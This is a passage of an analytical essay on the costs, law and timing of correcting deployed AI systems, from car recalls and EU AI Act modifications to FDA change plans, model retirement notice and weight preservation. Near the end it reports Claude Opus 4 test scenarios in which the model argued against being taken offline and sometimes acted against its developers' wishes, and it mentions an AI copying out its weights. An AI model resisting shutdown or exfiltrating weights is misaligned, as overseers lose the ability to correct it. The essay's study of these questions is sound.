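Distributing the update cost Tesla little. If each owner had needed a dealership visit that cost the company $100, the recall would have cost about $200 million. Even so, 28 months passed between the start of the investigation and the recall. Most of that time was spent establishing whether there was a defect and what Tesla should do about it, work that faster distribution would not have shortened.

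In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It had identified 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update and were believed to have been using Autopilot. These crashes do not prove that the update failed, since it could have prevented many others. NHTSA also had concerns from its own tests of updated cars, and it noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

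That last feature gave drivers control over part of a safety correction meant to change their own behaviour. Drivers who liked Autopilot because it let them pay less attention had the most reason to refuse. Tesla could have made the whole remedy compulsory, at the risk of annoying careful drivers. Users who can individually decline a correction can keep the fault without campaigning or threatening to leave.

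### Waymo and school buses

Waymo's taxis have no human driver who could undo a correction. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo owned the fleet and had already installed a new version by 17 November. The recall put the fault on the official record and gave NHTSA a repair to evaluate.

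The repair was incomplete. Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes by 20 November, some of them after Waymo updated its software, and reported more after the recall. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

The fault in Waymo's software was technically difficult to fix. Customers had no reason to want it kept, and the company could change the software without anyone's permission. For faults like this, a legal duty to test the repair and report the results may do more good than an earlier deadline for issuing it.

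### Repair or new defect

It was easy to tell that Waymo's cars were at fault, because traffic law specifies when a car must stop for a school bus. Such rules can also settle disputes over behaviour that users like. Tesla once let cars in a test programme roll slowly through some stop signs, as many human drivers do. Some drivers may have preferred this, but the law required a full stop, and in early 2022 Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the feature.

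There is no equivalent rule for how warm a chatbot should be. A duty to keep a product safe tells a developer to remove dangerous flattery, but doesn't say how much encouragement should remain. Suppose a developer corrects a companion app and three people then make claims under Europe's new liability rules:

| Claimant | Loss | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A user who became psychotic before the correction | Treatment costs and lost wages | Showing that a defect in the old version caused the illness |
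| A user who became clinically depressed when the companion turned cold | Treatment costs | Showing that the new version lacked the safety people could expect |
| An operator whose product stopped working | €50,000 in repairs | The directive excludes this kind of loss |

The second claim has some basis. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, and courts must consider the needs of a product's intended users. A company that sold AI companions to lonely people could foresee that a sudden change in a companion's personality would hurt some users. But the test is the product's safety, not its fitness for use, so a user who merely found the new version less enjoyable would have no claim.

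A consumer could instead argue under the Digital Content Directive that the corrected service no longer has the qualities the company advertised. If the company had promised a companion who would always agree with its user, removing that trait might breach the contract even though it made the service safer. The company could answer that it needed the change to meet the legal standard of safety. Its answer would be stronger if a specific law had required the change, because the liability directive exempts a manufacturer when complying with the law made the product defective.

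A developer that corrects an AI system on its own judgement risks lawsuits from people who say the correction went too far as well as from people who say it came too late. This gives it some reason to want precise orders from regulators. It can also reduce the risk by recording the harm it found, why a narrower change would not work and how it tested the new version, and by warning people and offering support.

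### Models that nobody can recall

All these duties depend on somebody still being able to change the product or switch it off. A developer that publishes a model's weights, as campaigners asked OpenAI to do with GPT-4o, can't do either to the copies people download. It can only delete the original download page or publish a corrected version.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM-2, then took it down about a day later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the weights and soon reposted them. By contrast, when OpenAI rolled back a ChatGPT update in April 2025, the rollback reached every account.

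A recall order could make a developer stop distributing a model's weights and warn the people it knows have downloaded them, but it could not guarantee that everyone stopped using the model. The European ban on intimate images made without consent allows for this limit. When people get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and the law gives open-source releases as an example. A hosted service can block a newly discovered workaround for all its users at once, but a provider of published weights may be able to do little more than release a safer version and ask people to use it.

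A developer that releases a model's weights commercially may still have to compensate people the model later injures if it was defective at release. The developer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the model was within its control. That period lasts until shutdown for a hosted model, but the developer could argue that it ended on the day of release for published weights. A court might reply that the developer could still publish updates. If the developer's argument succeeded, releasing the weights would protect it from liability for defects that became discoverable only afterwards.

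The new Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a business builds a model released this way into a product and sells it, the business is liable as the manufacturer, and the person who gave the model away is not. This puts the cost on a company that can at least update its own product. When someone runs the model privately and harms a third party with it, there may be no such company, in which case the victim can claim only from the person who used it.

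## When a correction needs fresh approval

In medicine and some other fields, a company has to show that an AI system meets safety requirements before selling it, and may have to show this again after changing it. These rules protect people from bad changes, but they also make good ones more expensive, so a company may find it cheaper to leave a known fault in an approved product than to fix it.

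Suppose a fault in a medical device does $100,000 of harm a month, and hospitals will use the device for another 24 months. The manufacturer bears 30% of the harm and can build and test a fix for $100,000. If it can release the fix immediately, it avoids $720,000 in losses, so it goes ahead. But suppose a regulator has to review the fix first, which takes five months and costs the manufacturer another $500,000. The fix then prevents only 19 months of harm, and the manufacturer would spend $600,000 to avoid $570,000 in losses. It therefore leaves the fault in place, even though the fix would save $1.3 million overall, after its costs.

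### Substantial modifications under the AI Act

Once the EU's rules on high-risk AI apply, a provider will have to complete a *conformity assessment* before selling a high-risk system. The assessment checks whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight. After a *substantial modification*, the law treats the system as new and requires another assessment. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

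CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, sets out the definition. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it does either of two things:

- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
- It alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

On this wording, a change could be substantial even if it only made the system safer. Retraining a hiring system so that it stops marking down older applicants changes its accuracy for different groups, which is relevant to compliance. The Commission may adopt a narrower reading. Under its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which has a similar definition, the test is whether an update brings new or greater risks.

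The burden of a new assessment depends on the product. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the law for that product, which often involves an independent assessor. CERRE notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company need not repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

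Providers also have little guidance on what will pass. A system that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply, but only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared as of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

The exemption for systems already on the market also covers new sales. Under the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the high-risk rules begin can keep selling the same model unless it significantly changes the design. In 2029, a company might therefore be able to sell new customers the faulty version of a hiring system under lighter rules than would apply to the corrected version.

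### Products built on a model that someone else updates

CERRE describes a hiring tool whose vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly changes the accuracy of the tool's predictions. It is unsettled whether this would be a substantial modification. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on the subject.

The vendor's best protection is to plan for the replacement in advance, but the Act is unclear about how much this helps. Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment, but it refers only to systems that "continue to learn" after sale. It may not cover a tool built on a fixed snapshot, which does not learn between versions. The general definition of a substantial modification may help more, because it excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, whether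 or not the system learns. Even so, a vendor would struggle to describe in detail a model that its supplier has not yet trained.

The developer of a general-purpose model can update it without a conformity assessment, because such a model has no single intended purpose and is not subject to one. The developer can release a change in a day that a vendor using the model needs months to reassess. A vendor that wants to avoid this will keep using a fixed version of the model, but will then also miss the developer's repairs.

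A vendor could instead correct the fault by fine-tuning the model itself. The European Commission says the vendor would take on a model developer's legal duties only if it modified the model significantly. The vendor would still have to decide whether the change to its own hiring tool was substantial.

The two companies must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus clarified that this requirement covers suppliers of AI models and added fines for violations. The rule sets no minimum notice for an update or a shutdown, however, and CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should tell each other about modifications. A small vendor will probably get whatever notice the developer offers everyone.

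### Change control plans for American medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing the device significantly. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the maker can avoid a submission for every such change by asking the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The FDA first issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

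*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists the three parts of a plan for modifying a device. The *description of modifications* states which changes the manufacturer may make, such as retraining the software on scans from a new type of machine. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change, and what results the changed device must achieve. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. If a change falls within the description and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without seeking new approval.

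The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, updated it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out in people without it. The makers did not split any patient's data between the training and test sets, so the software could not score well by recognising a patient it had already seen. They also compared the two versions on subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was no worse.

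Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan, according to a review of the agency's public summaries (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 2025). The share was 12% in radiology, which accounted for three-quarters of the devices, and 30% across all other specialties. The final guidance came out only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

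The same study shows how long a manufacturer without a plan might have to wait. The median review took 151 days for the 159 devices that followed the usual route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The median for the nine novel devices was 372 days. These figures are only a rough guide to corrections, because they cover reviews of all kinds and the FDA might review a small change to a familiar device faster.

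### A hospital triage tool whose model is shutting down

Suppose a device maker sells a tool that reads notes on patients arriving at an emergency department and ranks the patients by urgency. The FDA has cleared the tool with one snapshot of a general-purpose model, which runs on the model developer's servers. The developer finds that the model underrates symptoms that patients describe calmly, fixes this in a newer model, and announces that it will shut down the old snapshot.

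The developer can shut down a general-purpose model without the FDA's permission, but it has to give the notice its contract requires and offer access to the new model. It should also explain the fault so that the device maker can warn hospitals at once.

The device maker has to adapt its prompts and software to the new model, then run regression tests against the old version for different groups of patients. In this example, this work takes 60 days. If an authorised plan covers replacing the model, the device maker can then release the new version. Otherwise it has to make a submission and wait, here for the median of 151 days.

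The hospital has to test the new version on its own records, check any other systems that use the rankings, and train its nurses. Suppose this takes another 45 days. If the old snapshot shuts down before then, the nurses will have to rank patients without the tool.

The whole process takes 256 days with a new submission and 105 days with a plan:

| Developer's notice | With a new submission | With an authorised plan |
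|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 196 days without the tool | 45 days without the tool |
| 92 days | 164 days without the tool | 13 days without the tool |
| 180 days | 76 days without the tool | Ready 75 days early |
| 365 days | Ready 109 days early | Ready 260 days early |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and OpenAI gave 92 days for the last main snapshots of GPT-4o. With either notice period, the hospital would lose the tool for a while even if the device maker had a plan.

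The FDA can delay the device maker, and the device maker can delay the hospital. None of the three can make the developer wait, but they may be able to persuade it to. If many hospitals warned that their emergency departments would lose a tool they relied on, the developer might postpone shutting down the faulty model, perhaps for every other customer too.

The approval process could also give the developer leverage over the device maker. Suppose the device maker owes hospitals $10,000 in refunds for each day without the tool. With 180 days' notice and no plan, it would go 76 days without the tool and owe $760,000. The developer could charge it almost that much to keep the snapshot running for those 76 days, even if doing so cost the developer very little. Switching to a rival's model would not help the device maker, because that change would need a review as well. With a plan, the device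 maker would be ready before the shutdown and would have no reason to pay.

In the EU, AI that is part of a medical device will come under the high-risk rules in August 2028 if device law requires an outside assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers this settled now that lawmakers have agreed on the Digital Omnibus, although the European Commission's separate *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the list of product laws on which this depends. The device maker would have to decide whether replacing the model was a substantial modification. If a hospital connected the tool to a new model itself instead of waiting for the maker, and the change was substantial, the hospital would legally become the provider and have to complete the new assessment.

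### Whether a review is worth the delay

A fix can do more harm than the original fault, and a manufacturer in a hurry may not notice. The new triage model might stop underrating calm patients but give worse rankings to people who describe their symptoms in a second language. An independent review lets someone with no stake in the release date check for such problems.

In the device example at the start of this section, the review costs $500,000, and the old fault does another $500,000 of harm during the delay, for a total of $1 million. If one fix in ten is harmful and a review would catch 80% of those, it would stop a harmful fix 8% of the time. The review would then be worth its total cost only if a harmful fix would do more than $12.5 million of harm. A change to how a triage tool ranks patients in hundreds of hospitals could do that much harm, but a change to the layout of its reports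 almost certainly could not.

These proportions are invented, and the Fibresolve update does not provide real ones. The update shows that a manufacturer can keep strict tests without waiting for a new review. Because its makers released it, it does not show how often such tests stop harmful updates.

Both reviews and plans can miss harm that appears only when several systems work together. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for alarms after surgery. The maker of the first system updates it under a plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. If the update moves some of them into a lower risk class, the second system will wait for worse vital signs before it alerts a nurse, although nobody has tested it on those patients at that threshold. A regulator that reviewed only the first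 system might approve the update too.

### Plans as terms agreed before anyone is locked in

A change control plan resembles the clause in the heat-pump example that let the client change the design for a fee of 2 instead of 6. While the manufacturer and the regulator both still have good alternatives, they agree on how the product may change. Before the first sale, the FDA can reject a weak protocol without taking a working tool away from any hospital, and the manufacturer can still redesign the product. Once hospitals depend on the tool, rejecting a correction could leave them with the old fault or no tool at all.

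The modification protocol also resembles the contracts Maskin and Tirole proposed, in which the parties agree on results first and fill in the physical details later. The device maker cannot say which models will exist in three years, but it could propose that any replacement must recognise at least 95% of the patients who need immediate care and do no worse than the old model for any age group. The FDA might not accept such an open-ended description, because the device maker would know little about how the developer had trained the replacement.

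Plans also work better for expected changes than for surprises. If nobody thought to test how the triage tool treats calm patients, a replacement could pass every agreed test and still have the fault. If the repair needed something outside the plan, such as asking patients extra questions, the device maker would still have to make a new submission.

A broader plan covers more unexpected problems but leaves the regulator with less control. CERRE points out that companies face a similar choice under the AI Act, because the scope of the first assessment determines which later changes need a new one. It suggests that authorities could periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. This would let a company make each repair promptly but would raise compliance costs.

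## Ways to keep correction affordable

A change control plan makes corrections cheaper by settling their terms before hospitals depend on a tool. The classical remedies for hold-up, such as long-term contracts, options and reputation, can do something similar for other AI systems. Each of these measures protects what people have built around a model, but it can also keep a faulty version in use longer or encourage people to depend more on the model.

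### Firm shutdown dates

The closest thing to a long-term contract for a hosted model is a shutdown date that operators know before they build anything. Microsoft, which sells access to models from OpenAI and others through its cloud service, sets this date when it launches a finished model, usually for 18 months later. It says it won't grant extensions. After 12 months it stops accepting new customers for the model. It waits until 90 to 120 days before the shutdown to name a replacement, because a better model might appear in the meantime.

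Operators who buy directly from Anthropic know only a model's earliest possible retirement date at the start. In 2025, Anthropic gave them about six months' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 3, but for every retirement announced since that December it has given 60 to 62 days, at or just above its 60-day minimum.

A fixed retirement date helps an operator decide whether to invest in building on a model. Suppose an integration costs $36,000 to build and earns $3,000 a month, so it takes a year to recover its cost. If the model will be retired after 18 months, the integration is worth building only in the first six. An operator that arrives in month eight can see that it would lose money and decide not to build, so it won't later ask for the retirement to be delayed.

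Closing a model to new operators also limits the eventual cost of replacing it. If 100 operators a month start building on a model and none leave, 1,800 will depend on it after 18 months. If the developer stops accepting new operators after month 12, only 1,200 will. If each operator spends $5,000 adapting to the replacement, the total cost is $6 million instead of $9 million.

A firm retirement date works only if operators believe it. The GPT-4o versions that Microsoft retired in March 2026 dated from May and August 2024, which suggests that the 18-month limit has not always applied. Longer notice seems to help operators prepare, as Kim found, but any fault in the model also persists for the whole notice period.

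### Snapshots that expire

For a deployed model, an option could be the right to stay on an old snapshot until a set date. Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments choose to move to a new version when it becomes the default, to move only when the old one expires, or never to move automatically. Under the last setting, the operator's product stops working on the retirement date. The second setting gives operators time, and a correction still reaches those who do nothing, though some of them may not have tested it.

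OpenAI offers large organisations something similar inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, an administrator can turn on older models "for a limited transition period". Because an administrator has to turn them on, organisations with no strong preference move to the new model. But OpenAI doesn't say how long the period lasts, and without an end date customers may treat temporary access as permanent.

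An expiry date also has limited effect if another company still sells the same model. Operators that fine-tuned the August 2024 version of GPT-4o through Microsoft can use their models until October 2027, more than eight months after OpenAI shuts down models fine-tuned from that version on its own platform. The extra time helps those operators, but both companies would have to withdraw the model if it turned out to have a serious fault.

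### Compatibility gates

Extra time does little for an operator that doesn't test the replacement. *Test Before You Deploy* (April 2026) proposes *compatibility gates*, which are checks that a new model must pass before it enters an operator's product.

The operator first writes down measurable requirements for the model, based on what its product needs. It then groups its test prompts by the kind of damage a failure would do, runs each prompt several times and scores each group separately, so that a gain in programming can't hide a loss in security. In the paper's example, an assistant that writes code for databases has to pass more than 95% of its functional tests, follow the required format every time and commit no security violations. If the new model misses any threshold, the gate blocks the update until somebody reviews it. The operator may then rewrite the prompts, change the surrounding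 software or fall back on another model.

In the paper's own small trial, the researchers wrote 25 prompts, ran each three to five times on seven Claude models and checked much of the output by hand. Database and login functions stayed stable across models, but tasks that required structured data changed more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, and Sonnet 4 answered one request in JavaScript instead of Python. One database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test but failed a safety test the next day. The researchers suspected an unannounced change by Anthropic, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain it. They tested the models through Anthropic's website, where they could not pin a version. The trial shows that such tests can find regressions, but not that gates reduce failures in real products.

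The researchers also admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition. Strict thresholds are a particular problem when a system's answers vary. A model that breaks the required format once in 200 answers on average would fail a rule of perfect compliance about 63% of the time in a test of 200 answers. A model four times worse would pass the same rule about 60% of the time in a test of only 25 answers. More repetition helps, but an operator that ran 200 prompts 50 times each, the number of repetitions Xu and Wu used for their questions, would have to pay for and score 10,000 answers for every new version.

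A gate can also block a correction. In the earlier refund example, the retailer's correct decisions would have fallen from 94% to 88.5% after the developer made the model less compliant, so a gate set at 90% would have rejected the corrected model. Separate tests for wrongly paid claims would have shown that the new model was much better on the fault being corrected. The reviewer could then have seen that the retailer's prompt and software needed changing. But a gate measures only what the operator chose to test, and few operators will test for harm to people who are not their customers.

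### Separate tracks for urgent and ordinary changes

A developer can reserve the right to make urgent safety fixes immediately while promising notice of all other changes. OpenAI's exception for safety and compliance works this way, and Microsoft reserves an "emergency retirement" with shortened notice for models with security or compliance problems. Neither company says how serious the problem must be or how short the notice can get.

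Access to a deployed model can be withdrawn quickly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it disabled both for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, previously known weaknesses that other public models could also find. The government later lifted the controls, and access began returning on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

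Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, which must have limited the damage. But if Anthropic's account is right, customers lost two models for 19 days over a small risk. Whoever holds an emergency power will sometimes use it on weak evidence, and operators will suffer the consequences.

Notice periods have to vary with how much harm a fault does. Suppose 2,000 operators use a model, and shutting it down without warning costs each of them $10,000 in urgent repairs and lost business. With two months' notice this falls to $4,000, with six months to $1,000 and with a year to $500. Most operators wait until the end of the notice period to stop using the model, so assume that the fault does its full harm until then. A minor style fault, such as too many bullet points, does $50,000 of harm a month, while a dangerous fault does $10 million.

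| Notice | Operators' cost ($ million) | Cost plus harm, style fault ($ million) | Cost plus harm, dangerous fault ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 months | 8 | 8.1 | 28 |
| 6 months | 2 | 2.3 | 62 |
| 12 months | 1 | 1.6 | 121 |

Removing the style fault after a year and the dangerous fault immediately costs the least, at $21.6 million in total. If the developer had to use the same period for both, the cheapest option in the table would be two months, at $36.1 million.

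A partial fix can reduce the harm a fault does during a notice period. If the developer could add a filter on the first day that stopped 90% of the dangerous fault's harm, six months' notice would cost $8 million in total, compared with $20 million for an immediate shutdown. But if the filter stopped only half of the harm, six months would cost $32 million, and the developer should allow no more than about two months' notice. OpenAI's routing of sensitive GPT-4o conversations was a partial fix of this kind. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how much harm the router prevented, which OpenAI has not published.

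Faults such as flattery are hard to classify as urgent or ordinary because they are minor for most people but dangerous for a few. A developer also has reasons to misclassify faults and changes. It could call a cost-saving shutdown "urgent" to avoid the notice period, or call a dangerous fault "ordinary" to keep subscribers for longer. A contract could discourage false claims of urgency by requiring the developer to explain any emergency change within a few days and to compensate operators if an independent reviewer found no emergency. The compensation would have to be modest, or the developer might hesitate to act when the danger was real.

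### Portable histories and neutral code

Lower switching costs reduce what anyone can lose in a correction. In March 2026, Google introduced tools that import a person's saved memories and old conversations from other chatbots into Gemini. Sanglaji wrote in Google's *Make the switch* that starting again with an assistant "that doesn't know you can feel daunting". According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users download their history from ChatGPT or Claude and upload the file, which may take up to a day. Claude's version is simpler. Users ask their old chatbot to summarise what it knows about them and paste the answer into Claude, according to Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds*.

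These tools cannot move a model's character, and they can also make a developer more reluctant to correct a model. In the earlier example, a companion was worth $40 a month to its user, and a rival at the same price was worth $25. If a correction lowered the first companion's value to $30, the user would stay. But if importing her history made the rival worth $32, she would leave, and the rival might have the same fault. Portability protects her from hold-up by the developer, but it also gives her more leverage against the correction.

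Operators can reduce their switching costs by writing code that works with several developers' models, though they may have to give up features that only one developer offers. It also helps if operators keep prompts and tests in their own files. OpenAI used to store reusable prompts for operators and run their tests, but set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for both services. It told customers to move the prompts into their own code and the tests to a separate tool, Promptfoo, so operators that had used the services to prepare for model changes had another migration to make.

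Selectable styles, such as the warmth settings that OpenAI offered as a substitute for GPT-4o, help with the part of a user's investment that can't be saved in a file. If users can keep a friendly manner when the model changes, fewer of them have a reason to oppose the change. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* suggests a similar approach, in which users ask Claude to read their favorite conversations and write instructions for itself. Anthropic concedes that such methods are limited in how well they can reproduce an earlier model.

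They may also reproduce its faults. Someone whose favourite conversations were the most flattering could end up with instructions to flatter. A developer would need to test a correction at the warmest setting as well as the default, and perhaps limit how far users can turn up the warmth. An optional style can also affect people who never chose it, as happened when OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality spread goblin metaphors to the rest of ChatGPT.

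### Published commitments and Claude Opus 3

Reputation can support all these promises if breaking one seriously hurts the company that made it. It is doubtful that breaking a promise about notice periods does. After OpenAI halved its usual notice for GPT-4o's last main API snapshots, a customer complained in a thread on its developer forum of a shutdown "without required notice". A later listing of the forum showed 200 views and no replies for the thread.

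In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its models, including those in significant internal use. Its four reasons include that some users value a particular model even when a better one is available, and that researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Another is that retirement might matter to the models themselves if they have morally relevant experiences, which Anthropic called the most speculative of the four.

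The remaining reason came from safety tests in which Claude Opus 4, placed in fictional scenarios, argued against being taken offline, especially if its replacement didn't share its values. It strongly favoured ethical means, but when the test left it no ethical option, it sometimes took actions its developers would not want. Anthropic said training should address part of this problem, and that retiring models in ways they find less concerning could also help.

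Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a model, and Anthropic then provided both. The company cautions that a model's answers can depend on the context of the interview.

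Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that all paying users of Anthropic's chatbot can still choose the model, and operators and researchers can apply to use it through the API. After Opus 3 generated a request for somewhere to share its "musings", Anthropic also gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays planned for at least three months. Anthropic chose this model because many users loved its character and researchers found it unusually interesting. It made no commitment to do the same for other models, since the cost of serving old models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

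This was a generous way to handle a routine retirement, but we can learn little from it about correction. Anthropic had not withdrawn Opus 3 over a fault, and described it as the company's most aligned model when it came out. Keeping a model available because people love it would be much riskier if they loved it because of a fault, as may partly have been the case with GPT-4o.

### Whether keeping the weights makes retirement easier

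Preserving a model makes its retirement reversible, which should make the decision to retire it easier. The developer doesn't need to be certain that the replacement is better, because it can bring the old model back if the replacement proves worse. Users also have less to fear, because the loss may not be permanent.

The possibility of bringing a model back also gives people a reason to campaign for it. Suppose a user values a model's return at $100, and campaigning would take $5 worth of her time. Campaigning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. No campaign can bring back a deleted model, but one could succeed if the developer has promised to keep the weights, and a case like Opus 3 makes success look more likely.

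Reactions to Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights suggest that preservation does not end demands for access. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise and asked for practical ways to keep some access to earlier models. Another essay was titled *Model Weight Preservation is not enough*. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, still objected strongly to how AI companies retire models. Starlight reported that newer Claude models were much less averse to retirement than older ones, but suspected that this reflected an unhealthy adaptation, not progress. These are the views of a few committed writers, and nobody has compared protests over preserved models with protests over deleted ones.

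A developer could keep most of the benefit by saying in advance when it would bring a model back. It might restore one if the replacement failed at important tasks, but never make a version withdrawn for safety reasons generally available again. If users believed the developer would keep to this rule, they would expect any campaign against a safety correction to fail. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 would make such a rule harder to believe.

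If a model is dangerous enough, even storing its weights privately may be a mistake. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström (2025) imagined a model that is found, months after release, to be extremely capable at building biological weapons. Someone might steal the weights, or an AI system might copy them out, so he argued that Anthropic should be free to destroy them and should not have promised to preserve model weights. He also argued that companies should not adopt any policy to avoid provoking an AI, because they should never have deployed a model that requires such a policy.

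A reader replying to Häggström proposed keeping such weights offline and isolated, as laboratories keep smallpox. This would preserve the model for study and honour Anthropic's promise. Some risk of theft would remain, and deletion would be safer if researchers had little left to learn from the model.
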